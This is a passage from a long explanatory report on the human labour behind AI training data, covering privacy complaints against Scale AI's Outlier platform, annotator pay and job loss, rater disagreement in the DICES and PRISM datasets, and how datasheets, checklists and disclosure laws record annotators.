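| Trackers | Firms including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive data while people work | Its privacy policy discloses tracking and sharing data with advertising networks |
| Identity checks | Workers must repeatedly scan their faces and documents for the firm Persona | The checks prevent fraud |
| Access requests | Four workers asked for their data and got no answer | It rejects the complaints as a whole |

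EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May showed connections to seven tracking services. The French complaint alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. A lawyer for noyb asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) notes that Meta, which owns Facebook, is also a customer of Scale AI and has owned 49% of it since June 2025.

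Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said contributors consent to its practices, and that it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training, including accounts on Outlier. If a client pays for a physicist, the platform has to know that the physicist hasn't sold the account to someone else. This fraud is a good reason to check identities, though perhaps not to check them so often or to keep the data for up to two years. It doesn't explain why an advertising network needs to receive data from the page where somebody is working.

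The company's reply also makes consent sound simpler than it is. Some projects use a separate tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute, which can include private messages and other tabs. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes Scale AI's notice on this tool, dated August 2026. According to the notice, the company's legal basis for the captures under the GDPR is its "legitimate interests" rather than consent, which requires weighing its needs against the worker's rights. Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. In severe cases, a single capture can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay.

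By early November no regulator had ruled on the complaints. Scale AI has no main office in the European Union, so no single authority leads the case. Regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria will each decide separately and could reach different conclusions.

### Is good pay enough?

For many people these are good jobs. They can work from home at hours they choose, often for more than any other part-time work would pay. Dzieza's feature, in a line quoted by Longreads, says that fast and lucky workers with the right expertise "can make decent money". Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers* calls the work lucrative side income at a time when jobs are scarce. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) says that engineers who spend their days finding a model's weaknesses also learn where people are still needed. That knowledge goes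 out of date quickly, because developers pay to have weaknesses found so that they can fix them.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the work is "side income" or a worker's main income. Bianet lists people with full-time jobs among the workers, along with laid-off staff, underemployed writers and new graduates. When a project disappears, a lawyer who grades contracts on Saturdays loses some extra income, whereas Katya lost the money she needed for rent. Both work under the same contract, so a satisfied lawyer and a desperate copywriter can both describe it accurately.

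In the Nairobi trial, most of the gain for people referred to Sama came from longer and steadier hours, at modest pay. The marketplaces, by contrast, pay well but don't guarantee any hours. Raising the rate further would help with that only if people could save enough in the good months, and Mimi, a single mother, would still not know which months she could work. Paying people for time on standby, or for a minimum number of hours once they have passed the induction, would address the problem more directly and move some of the risk to the client.

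Higher pay doesn't remove the fear of replacement either. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," the video editor Katie Williams said in a remark that Futurism reprinted. Some of Dzieza's interviewees had already lost jobs to AI. Chris discovered that his old employer was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. A tutor named Ernest lost his job to a chatbot, then began marking, to the millisecond, when speakers in recordings start and stop talking.

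In these cases, some people lost work to AI and then took jobs training it, but that isn't evidence that the rubrics they write will eliminate the jobs that remain. The weak job market has other causes, and a model that passes a rubric for writing scripts may still write scripts that nobody wants to film. But developers are paying for the chance that the training works, and sometimes they want only tasks their models can't yet do. If the training succeeds, the expert's assignment ends and demand for the profession falls.

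An individual still has little reason to refuse. If Horgan turned Mercor down, the company would write to another science writer. The fee goes to whoever accepts, while any loss of work falls on the whole profession, including people who were never asked. Screenwriters or radiologists could bargain over this only as a group, for instance by demanding a share of later revenue. Contracts that forbid them to tell colleagues who the client is make it harder to organise.

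## DICES and PRISM: whether it matters who the annotators are

Like HealthBench's scores, most datasets don't show where the people who made them disagreed. DICES and PRISM keep every judgement with facts about the person who made it, so researchers can check whether different kinds of people judge differently. DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and PRISM contains ratings of answers from 21 language models.

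### The lynching tree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States. The other, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item.

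For DICES-350, the team tried to recruit equal numbers from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After it dropped 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained. There were 57 women and 47 men, and across both groups 25 raters were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe, and the rest were unsure.

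In one conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. They suggest that the history of racist violence explains the gap.

Across all the conversations in both parts, though, race alone made no clear difference, while some combinations of characteristics did. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were less than half those of a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call one unsafe. A statistical model that included such combinations explained 60.4% of the variation in ratings, the same as one that treated race, gender, age and education separately.

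### Fifteen hundred people and 21 models

PRISM's participants chose what to talk about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowd platform Prolific. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. They then each held up to six conversations, including two on subjects that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they lived.

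Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model whose answer they rated highest. Participants received no guidelines about what made an answer good. PRISM contains 8,011 of these conversations, with 68,371 rated answers.

The ranking of the models changed with who was asked. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not when people could ask about anything.

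In DICES-350, everyone judged the same conversations, so a difference between groups has to come from the raters. In PRISM, two people who rate a model differently may do so because they asked it different things. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people with equal numbers of each type of conversation, but couldn't remove it.

### Seven against three

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply, seven from group A and three from group B. Everyone in B calls it harmful, and so does one person in A.

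| | Harmful | Safe | Share who disagree with the label "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Group B | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Under majority voting, the label is "safe" by six votes to four, regardless of group. In training, this label pushes the model towards "safe" as strongly as if all ten people had found the reply harmless. In testing, a model that predicts "harmful" loses a point. If the requester also rejects work that differs from the most common answer, as some on Mechanical Turk did, the three people in B lose their pay and perhaps the chance to rate the next batch.

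If each group kept voting as it did here, hiring more people in the same proportions wouldn't change the label, since 70 from A and 30 from B would still split 60 to 40. The label would change only if B made up more than five twelfths of the raters (about 42%). With a small panel, the label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. Three people drawn at random from these ten would have a "harmful" majority one time in three.

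In the example, the label depends on how many people the requester happened to recruit from each group, and nobody can tell this from the label alone. This doesn't mean that B is right.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 100 people from the US participants, let each panel pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model would suit everyone else. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to pick models that suited the US sample better on average but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

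### How much a rater's background explains

*The Consensus Trap* makes the strongest general case that annotators' backgrounds matter. In it, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation published in seven research venues between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that annotators' experiences shape their labels, and that majority voting typically favours a Western, White and male point of view. They also find that most of the research concerns the richer parts of the world.

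The review sorts the papers by theme and doesn't pool their measurements, so it can't show how large the effect of background usually is. Recent statistical studies have tried to measure this effect, and most find that demographics explain little.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets, including DICES-990 and PRISM. Their starting point was a simple equation:

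rating = overall average + rater's usual strictness + item's severity + leftover error

They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. These accounted for an average of about 5% of the difference in strictness between raters, with 7.4% for DICES-990 and 2.7% for PRISM. The part of the world a rater came from also accounted for about 5%.

Yet the same study finds that 13% of the conversations in DICES-990 were probably unsafe according to only one cultural group, usually the one that included the Indian raters. The two results are compatible because the first concerns average strictness. If one group objects more to jokes about religion and another objects more to violence, they could disagree about many individual items but be equally strict overall, so group membership would explain none of the variation in strictness.

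The 13% is less certain than the 5%. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item if it was more likely than not that a majority of exactly one group would call it unsafe. Some items could meet that test by chance when both groups were nearly evenly split. With a stricter threshold, the share across the datasets drops from roughly 10% to 3%.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examines how annotators' characteristics combine with features of the text in four datasets of offensive and hateful language. In two of them, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own once the model accounted for differences between individuals and between texts. Combinations did have effects. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and in another, women seemed to react more strongly to slurs about prostitution.

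Such patterns may not be stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so a missing effect may just be weak.

Groups of annotators can also differ widely when demographics explain only a small share of the variance. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, and demographics and random error together accounted for the other 8%. But the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator. If most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly not, the groups can disagree sharply about the rest without adding much to the overall variation.

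Other studies point to differences between individuals. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could predict each person's ratings on five tasks, one of them DICES-350. The model's predictions improved somewhat when it was given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and much more when it was given an arbitrary ID number that let it learn from that person's other ratings. The demographic details hardly helped it predict the ratings of people whose ratings it had never seen.

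The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that moral values influence judgements of what is offensive more than geography or culture does. It warns against inferring what one person thinks from a group's average. Munir and colleagues also object to using age, gender and race as stand-ins for experience, so they and the statisticians disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Guidelines also affect the labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one definition, from descriptive ones, under which they give their own views. Strict guidelines can reduce the influence of annotators' backgrounds, but they replace it with the influence of the requester's definition, as happened in the annotation offices.

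For DIVE, a later dataset by some of the DICES team, 637 people gave their own views on 1,000 AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a probability of 0.57 that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55. Five raters trained in a safety policy had judged the same images, and *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) finds that on average 4.09 of the five agreed. That average could not have been below three, because at least three of five people always agree on a choice between two answers. The 637 raters did not have the policy, so the comparison can't show how much of their disagreement the policy would have removed.

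### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative to majority voting is to keep the full distribution of labels and train the model to predict it, for example that 40% of raters would call a conversation harmful. The votes are easy to store, but collecting enough of them takes a lot of labour. At the median time of two minutes per conversation, DICES-350's 104 raters spent about 1,200 hours on 350 conversations, compared with the 58 hours that five raters would have needed.

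A distribution doesn't record who disagreed. The 40% in the example could be all of group B plus one other person, or four people with nothing in common. A moderation system also has to either remove the reply or leave it up, so somebody must choose a threshold. A 30% threshold would remove the reply, while a 50% threshold would leave it up. The developer who uses the data usually makes this choice, perhaps years after the raters have left.

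Another approach is to model each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trains one shared model to predict each annotator's labels as a separate task. This needs many labels from each person and an ID that links them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, which should need less data per person and no demographic information. But both methods can only predict the labels of people already in the dataset. The developer also still has to combine the predictions, and B is outvoted again if they do so by majority.

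*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the developer makes that choice openly by specifying a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The software picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and repeats this with other matching juries before giving a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the decisions. The large increase for non-binary people suggests that the dataset had very few of them, so the software may have been predicting a whole group's opinion from a handful of people. Nobody asked the annotators whether they wanted to serve on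 the juries.

Dataset builders could also assign extra raters only to the items that need them. Saakyan and colleagues trained language models to find items that just one cultural group would call unsafe, with moderate success. Language models were unreliable at predicting each group's verdict in place of the raters. The researchers tested only small models, so stronger ones may do better.

Most teams don't use any of these methods. Of the hate-speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, 48 settle disagreements by simple majority and nine discard the disputed items. Munir and colleagues report that AI teams worry that subjective labels will make their results hard to reproduce. Cost is another reason. Maurer and colleagues concede that research groups with little money can't pay for many annotations of every item.

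### Whose judgement should count

**Experts** can recognise problems that other people miss, such as dangerous medical advice that sounds sensible to anyone without training. In 30% of the DICES-350 conversations, safety specialists chose "unsafe" when most raters had chosen "safe", and the reverse happened in 4%. But these specialists worked for the company and wrote its rating guidelines, so their labels partly measure whether a conversation broke company policy. Experts also disagree, as the clinicians in the Dutch hospitals did.

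Affected groups suffer the harm and often understand it best. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), members of the group a statement targets often judge it differently from the majority and may know its context better. Munir and colleagues cite research in which experts overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities understood of simplified texts. The experts could have checked by asking the intended readers. It is harder to decide who speaks for a group, because its members can disagree. For example, 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. Giving the targets of abuse the final word also means asking them to read a lot of it, which can harm them, as it harmed the moderators in Nairobi.

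Users have to live with the product, and they want different things. The most popular model in PRISM's US sample would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% by chance. This is a good argument for letting people adjust a chatbot's tone or politics, but a poor one for letting them decide what it may say about others, because the insults they enjoy hurt someone else. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human.

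**A representative public** has the best claim to set limits that apply to everyone, including people who never use the system. No company or pressure group decides whose views prevail, and people who are outvoted had the same chance of being asked as everyone else. In PRISM, larger representative panels usually chose better models for the population than smaller ones did. But representation doesn't protect minorities if the majority still decides. If B is 30% of the country, the panel with three members from B and seven others is representative, and the majority still labels the conversation "safe".

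These arguments suit different questions, and DICES-350 raters answered several kinds about each conversation. Whether a reply contains misinformation is mostly a matter for experts. Members of a group should have more weight in judging whether a reply demeans that group, and it seems reasonable to ask the public whether a chatbot should take political sides. The overall label combines these questions, because a "yes" to any of them makes a conversation unsafe. The dataset also keeps the separate answers, so a developer could give each question to different judges.

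### What raters reveal about themselves

This research requires recording demographic details about the raters, and a few of these can identify someone. Orlikowski and colleagues found that such details helped their model mainly with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, so the details worked like an ID number. A colleague or relative who knew that one of these raters had taken part could use the same details to find their answers.

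PRISM participants disclosed far more about themselves. The dataset links their religion, ethnicity, marital status and country of birth to their own descriptions of their values and to their conversations about subjects such as abortion. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal information and banned users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that a risk remains. Participants received roughly £10.50 for about 70 minutes, at a rate of £9 an hour.

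Collecting data that better explains disagreement would increase the risk to raters' privacy. Moral values may predict ratings better than demographics do, but many people would rather disclose their age than their moral values. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording the country where raters were born or have lived longest, but warn that more data about raters makes them easier to identify.

Combining small groups of raters helps protect their identities but makes the results harder to interpret. To preserve anonymity, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters in a category called "Other", with one person who had chosen that label and two who had preferred not to state their race. The odds that this group would rate a conversation as something other than safe were 2.6 times those of White raters. This was one of the clearest racial differences in the study,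 but nobody can tell which of the seven raters account for it.

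## Datasheets, checklists and disclosure laws: what gets written down about annotators

DICES and PRISM store details about each rater in the data itself. For most datasets, the paper introducing the dataset has, at best, a paragraph about the annotators. Since 2018, researchers have proposed standard forms for this information, and conferences have added checklists. Laws in Europe and California now require AI developers to describe their training data, though not necessarily the people who labelled it.

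### Three questionnaires

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description of its texts, its speakers and its annotators. Researchers at the time usually described annotators only as experts or crowd workers, and often didn't even name the language they studied. Two surveys that Bender and Friedman cite found this omission in between 33% and 81% of papers, and the unnamed language always seemed to be English.

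Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that data statements answer the question "What are the demographic characteristics of the annotators and annotation guideline developers?" The suggested answer covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, but not pay. It is meant to help later users judge the labels. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) added the number of annotators and their proficiency in the language. It also suggested linking to a separate document about the annotation process, which could include how the annotators were compensated.

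Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. Their form includes the question "Who was involved in the data collection process", with students, crowd workers and contractors as examples, followed by "how were they compensated".

Read strictly, the datasheet's question about pay covers the people who collect data, not the people who label it. The later questions on labelling are about the procedure. A builder of ImageNet could answer the pay question truthfully by describing the Princeton team that ran the searches, without mentioning the crowd workers who sorted the results. Gebru and colleagues wrote the form mainly for dataset creators and users. They also hoped it would help policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is included,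 but they don't list annotators among its readers.

Many researchers interpret the question more broadly. The datasheet for *MoCa* (2023), which compares language models' moral and causal judgements with people's, reports that one of the graduate students who collected the texts was paid $15 an hour. It also reports $2,500 for 205 hours of annotation on Prolific, which works out to $12.20 an hour. The datasheet for *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, states that qualified lawyers collected the data during their normal working time. An employer therefore paid for the work, but the datasheet doesn't give the amount.

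Information about the people who collected a dataset is hard to recover later. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the datasheet form for machine translation. The form is meant for experts who may not have built the dataset. It omits the question about who collected the data and how they were compensated, because dataset builders rarely publish the answer.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a form specifically for documenting crowdsourced annotation. Its 25 questions cover a project from the wording of the task to the upkeep of the finished dataset. They include "How much were annotators compensated?" and "What are the precise instructions that were provided to annotators?"

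| Subject | Data Statements, 2018 | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' background | Six characteristics | Only the type of worker | Group statistics and their likely effect on the labels |
| Pay | No question | Amount, for data collection | Amount, and any pay standard the builder used |
| Instructions | No question | No separate question | Exact text, and how the builder checked that it was clear |
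| Risks to annotators | No question | No question | Which risks, and whether annotators knew beforehand |
| Withdrawing data later | No question | For people the data is about | For annotators |

Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form with an imaginary set of 20,000 tweets that annotators rate for toxicity. The builder chooses annotators who have experienced online harassment because they are likely to recognise it. A few lines away, the builder has to acknowledge that the task could bring back past trauma. Someone who had simply posted the job on a platform might never have considered those two facts together.

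Even this form has gaps. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowd workers had done work that was rejected or never paid for, but none of their 25 questions covers how many submissions the requester rejected. They also cite an estimate that for every paid hour, workers spend 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks. A builder who pays $15 an hour can honestly enter that figure, but by that estimate the average worker earns $15 for 78 minutes, or about $11.50 an hour.

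### Documenting the work as well as the data

All three forms are for dataset builders to complete. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Documenting Data Production Processes* that this is too narrow. A datasheet describes a dataset at one moment, but the instructions and categories keep changing while people work on it, and the workers who deal with those changes have little say in what gets recorded. The researchers therefore wanted to document how data is produced and to design the documents with data workers.

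They spent two and a half years on this with the same companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia that Miceli had studied earlier. They held 33 interviews, some with clients, and five online workshops. The workshops included 13 workers in Argentina and 13 in Syria. The Bulgarian company managed the Syrian workers through a local partner. Participants received €15 an hour.

At first, the Argentine company used documentation mostly to measure workers. Noah, an annotator, described three metrics of individual performance and said a fourth was coming. The quality department turned them into a "scoreboard" that everyone in the company could see. The researchers pointed out that this fit poorly with the company's stated mission of helping workers develop, and a co-founder agreed.

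By the time the researchers returned in 2020, the company had promoted Nati, the quality analyst from the petrol-station project, to redesign the documents. Her team asked staff what they needed and dropped some old practices. The new documents recorded how each project worked and what people had learned from it, partly because knowledge kept being lost as workers left. The researchers' criticism may have contributed to these changes, but it's hard to say how much, because the company was already changing its practices when they got back in touch.

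Participants in the interviews and workshops favoured documents through which workers could learn about the task, the team and the payment, and send comments back to the client. In Sofia, Ali could have learned from such a document what his pictures of dented cars were for, and annotators could have used it to point out that the list of ethnicities had no label for people like themselves.

Miceli and colleagues call such a document a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that keeps a common core while different groups use it in their own ways. An annotator might use a project document to look up a rule, and an engineer might use it months later to find out why the rule changed.

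The workshops also showed that managers can control who takes part in such a process. The Argentine managers repeatedly declined to invite a client and turned down a session for workers alone, citing scheduling. The Argentine workers therefore discussed documentation in front of their bosses, and may have said less about pay and targets than they would have among themselves. The Bulgarian series did end with a session for the Syrian workers without managers or clients.

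Organisers who do the data work themselves can document it without asking for permission. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) draws on running notes that the organisers of World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food, kept while they built it, and on reflections that nine of them wrote four months after collection ended. The record is rich, but keeping one like it requires people with the time and freedom to write.

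### What 2,667 annotation tasks reported

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers actually write down about annotators in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. The team searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the field's main venues from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". This produced 1,603 papers with usable descriptions of annotation. Since one paper may describe students doing one task and crowd workers doing another, the team counted tasks separately and found 2,667.

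A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check the model, 12 people first filled in the same form for 41 papers containing 72 tasks. At least two of them read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reader. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while the human readers had matched one another 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the human readers. The manual work cost about €6,300, or roughly €150 a paper. The model's large-scale extraction cost €8,300, or about €5 a paper.

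| Information | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Exact amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
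| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |

The model recorded a pay status for 1,491 tasks, but only 744 of their descriptions gave an amount. Another 387 mentioned payment without an amount, and the remaining 360 were marked "free", which the model could infer when the authors had labelled the data themselves. Even excluding the "free" tasks, fewer than one in three of all task descriptions gave a figure that a reader could compare with a minimum wage.

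The rate for expertise is inflated because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge, such as rating whether a sentence is fluent. The papers described the annotators' expertise for 78% of the remaining 1,606 tasks.

### How to score 0.6 in one sentence

Kunilovskaya and colleagues combined these items into a score for each task:

score = number of applicable items reported / number of applicable items

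Ten items apply to every task: recruitment, expertise, education, language proficiency, training, the number of annotators, the number of items they labelled, pay, released guidelines, and whether the team filtered out bad annotations afterwards. Others depend on the task. For instance, agreement and adjudication don't count when there is only one annotator. For subjective topics such as hate speech, the team also records the annotators' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

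Suppose a paper on extracting drug names contains one sentence about annotation: "One paid nurse labelled 200 notes." Only the ten general items apply, because the subject doesn't count as subjective. The sentence covers recruitment, expertise, the number of annotators, the number of notes and pay. It also earns a point for education, because describing an annotator as an expert counts as reporting their education. That gives the paper 6/10, or 0.6. If the subject had counted as subjective, the paper would have scored 6/15, or 0.4.

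A reader of that sentence still doesn't know what the nurse earned, what instructions she had, or whether she did the work after a night shift. Adding "$50 an hour" wouldn't change the score, because any mention of payment counts equally. The score measures how many subjects a paper mentions and is a poor guide to how much it explains.

### A checklist without a clear effect

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs most of these venues, introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist that asks authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards, using an interrupted time series:

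score = a + b × year + c × after + d × after × year

"After" is 0 up to 2021 and 1 from 2022. If the years are counted from 2022, b is the yearly rise before the checklist, c is any jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly rise. Comparing only the averages before and after would attribute improvements already under way to the checklist. For example, if scores had risen by 0.03 a year from 0.40 to 0.49 in 2021, a score of 0.53 in 2022 would be only 0.01 above the trend.

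Scores rose steadily until 2021, rose slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The team found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement after the checklist was introduced. The table still shows large gains because much of the rise came before the checklist.

One explanation is that the checklist formalised habits that were already spreading. It was based on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so many authors had probably seen similar questions. A change in the mix of papers could be at most part of the explanation. Researchers increasingly use annotators to judge models' answers, and they describe those annotators less fully than the ones who build datasets, but reporting levelled off for both kinds of task at about the same time.

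The checklist may still have helped the weakest venues. Papers at two of the three largest conferences started well below those at the third, and the gap narrowed. The test is also too weak to rule out a moderate effect, because the earlier trend is based on four years of data, the venues adopted the checklist at different times, and nobody knows whether the early rise would have continued without it.

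The audit found papers by searching for words like "annotator", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation, so the true rates across the field may be lower. The team compared its collection with a random sample and found mostly modest differences, in both directions. The model agreed with the human readers 81% of the time on whether annotators were paid, but only 53% of the time on how expert they were. The audit covers published research, where authors have reviewers to satisfy, so it can't measure what companies record about annotators whose data never appears in a paper.

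### What developers and legislators leave out

The reports that AI companies publish with their models tend to be brief about annotators. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI described a team of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI and included a survey of their backgrounds. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 mentioned "human trainers" as one source of training data but gave no further detail about them. In a short passage on crowd workers in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it used only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but it didn't name the platforms or give a pay rate.

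Companies can be more forthcoming when the annotators' qualifications make the product look good, as OpenAI was about HealthBench's physicians.

Disclosure laws can leave out the work of annotators. California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including the data's sources, copyright, personal information, collection dates and the use of synthetic data, but none of the twelve is labour. The closest are the types of labels in the data and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. A company can comply by stating that its data has toxicity labels, without mentioning that people read the passages to label them.

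The European Union's AI Act requires a similar summary from companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The template covers the model, the sources of its data, and steps such as respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content. Companies could mention commissioned work under "other sources", but they don't have to say who labelled or ranked the data, where those people worked or what they earned.

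These omissions follow from the laws' purposes. The European summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights over the content, and annotators seldom have such rights. Another part of the AI Act mentions labelling procedures, in the technical file that makers of high-risk systems must keep for regulators. This information concerns whether the labels are sound, and the public can't see it.

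### Who benefits from the paperwork

Bender and colleagues admit that a good data statement "takes time and thought". A small team that has to answer all 25 questions of CrowdWorkSheets, on top of a conference checklist, may reasonably wonder whether anyone will read the answers. Most of the work comes from reconstructing facts afterwards. A team that pays its annotators knows the rate on the day it pays them, and the useful part of *MoCa*'s answer is a few lines long. Bender and colleagues recommend planning from the start to collect such details, and stating when something is unknown instead of abandoning the document.

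Privacy is a more serious objection. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint, as an example of thorough reporting, part of a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues, who had 14 annotators label online attacks in Indonesian and other languages. The paper gives the group's ages, genders and languages, and says one annotator was from Flores and another from Sumatra. These details help readers judge the labels, but they might identify someone who would prefer not to be known for this work. Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators' permission and giving ranges instead of exact values. The 2021 guide advises describing the group as a whole, though even that may reveal too much when the group has only 14 people.

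This privacy problem mostly concerns details about who the annotators are. A datasheet can give the hourly rate, the number of rejected tasks and whether counselling was available without identifying anyone, so workers' privacy is a weak reason to withhold those facts.

Trade secrets also justify some omissions, but fewer than companies claim. Detailed instructions can reveal what an unreleased model is meant to do. A list of suppliers might help a rival, though it would also help a journalist or a union. A pay range reveals very little about a model. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing the data statement even when the dataset has to stay private, and a company could likewise publish a page on working conditions.

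The objection that documentation replaces better conditions is the hardest to answer, because a form can accurately report bad pay without improving it. An ethics statement can be true but uninformative, like the TheraAgent paper's note that participation was voluntary. Documents can also be used against workers, as the scoreboard in Buenos Aires was. The audit measured only reporting, so the rise from 18% to 32% in the share of tasks with a stated pay amount doesn't mean that anyone earned more.

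Still, it is hard to debate a wage that nobody outside the company knows. The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama became a public issue because a journalist obtained the documents. Requiring companies to disclose pay would make such comparisons routine, provided that someone with an interest in the figures reads them and can act on them. A requester who fills in a form about its own conduct has an incentive to describe that conduct favourably, which is a reason to let workers keep their own records. A workers' union and the organisation PersonalData.IO did this in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), using members' experience to work out which companies were involved. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli describes handing the research itself to data workers.

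## The Data Workers' Inquiry: workers who document their own labour

Since 2023 the Data Workers' Inquiry has paid data workers to research their own workplaces. Each worker chooses a question, interviews colleagues and publishes the results as an essay, a comic, a film or a podcast. Miceli leads the project at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research group, together with two institutions in Berlin. By 2025, 25 workers from ten countries had produced 21 works.

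### A hundred questions from 1880

The idea comes from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published 100 questions for French workers about their jobs. He wanted "exact and positive knowledge" of their conditions, and the Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* quotes a passage in which he argued that only workers could supply it. He also hoped that answering the questions would make workers more politically aware. Others have since revived the method, including the collective Kolinko, which studied call centres in 1999.

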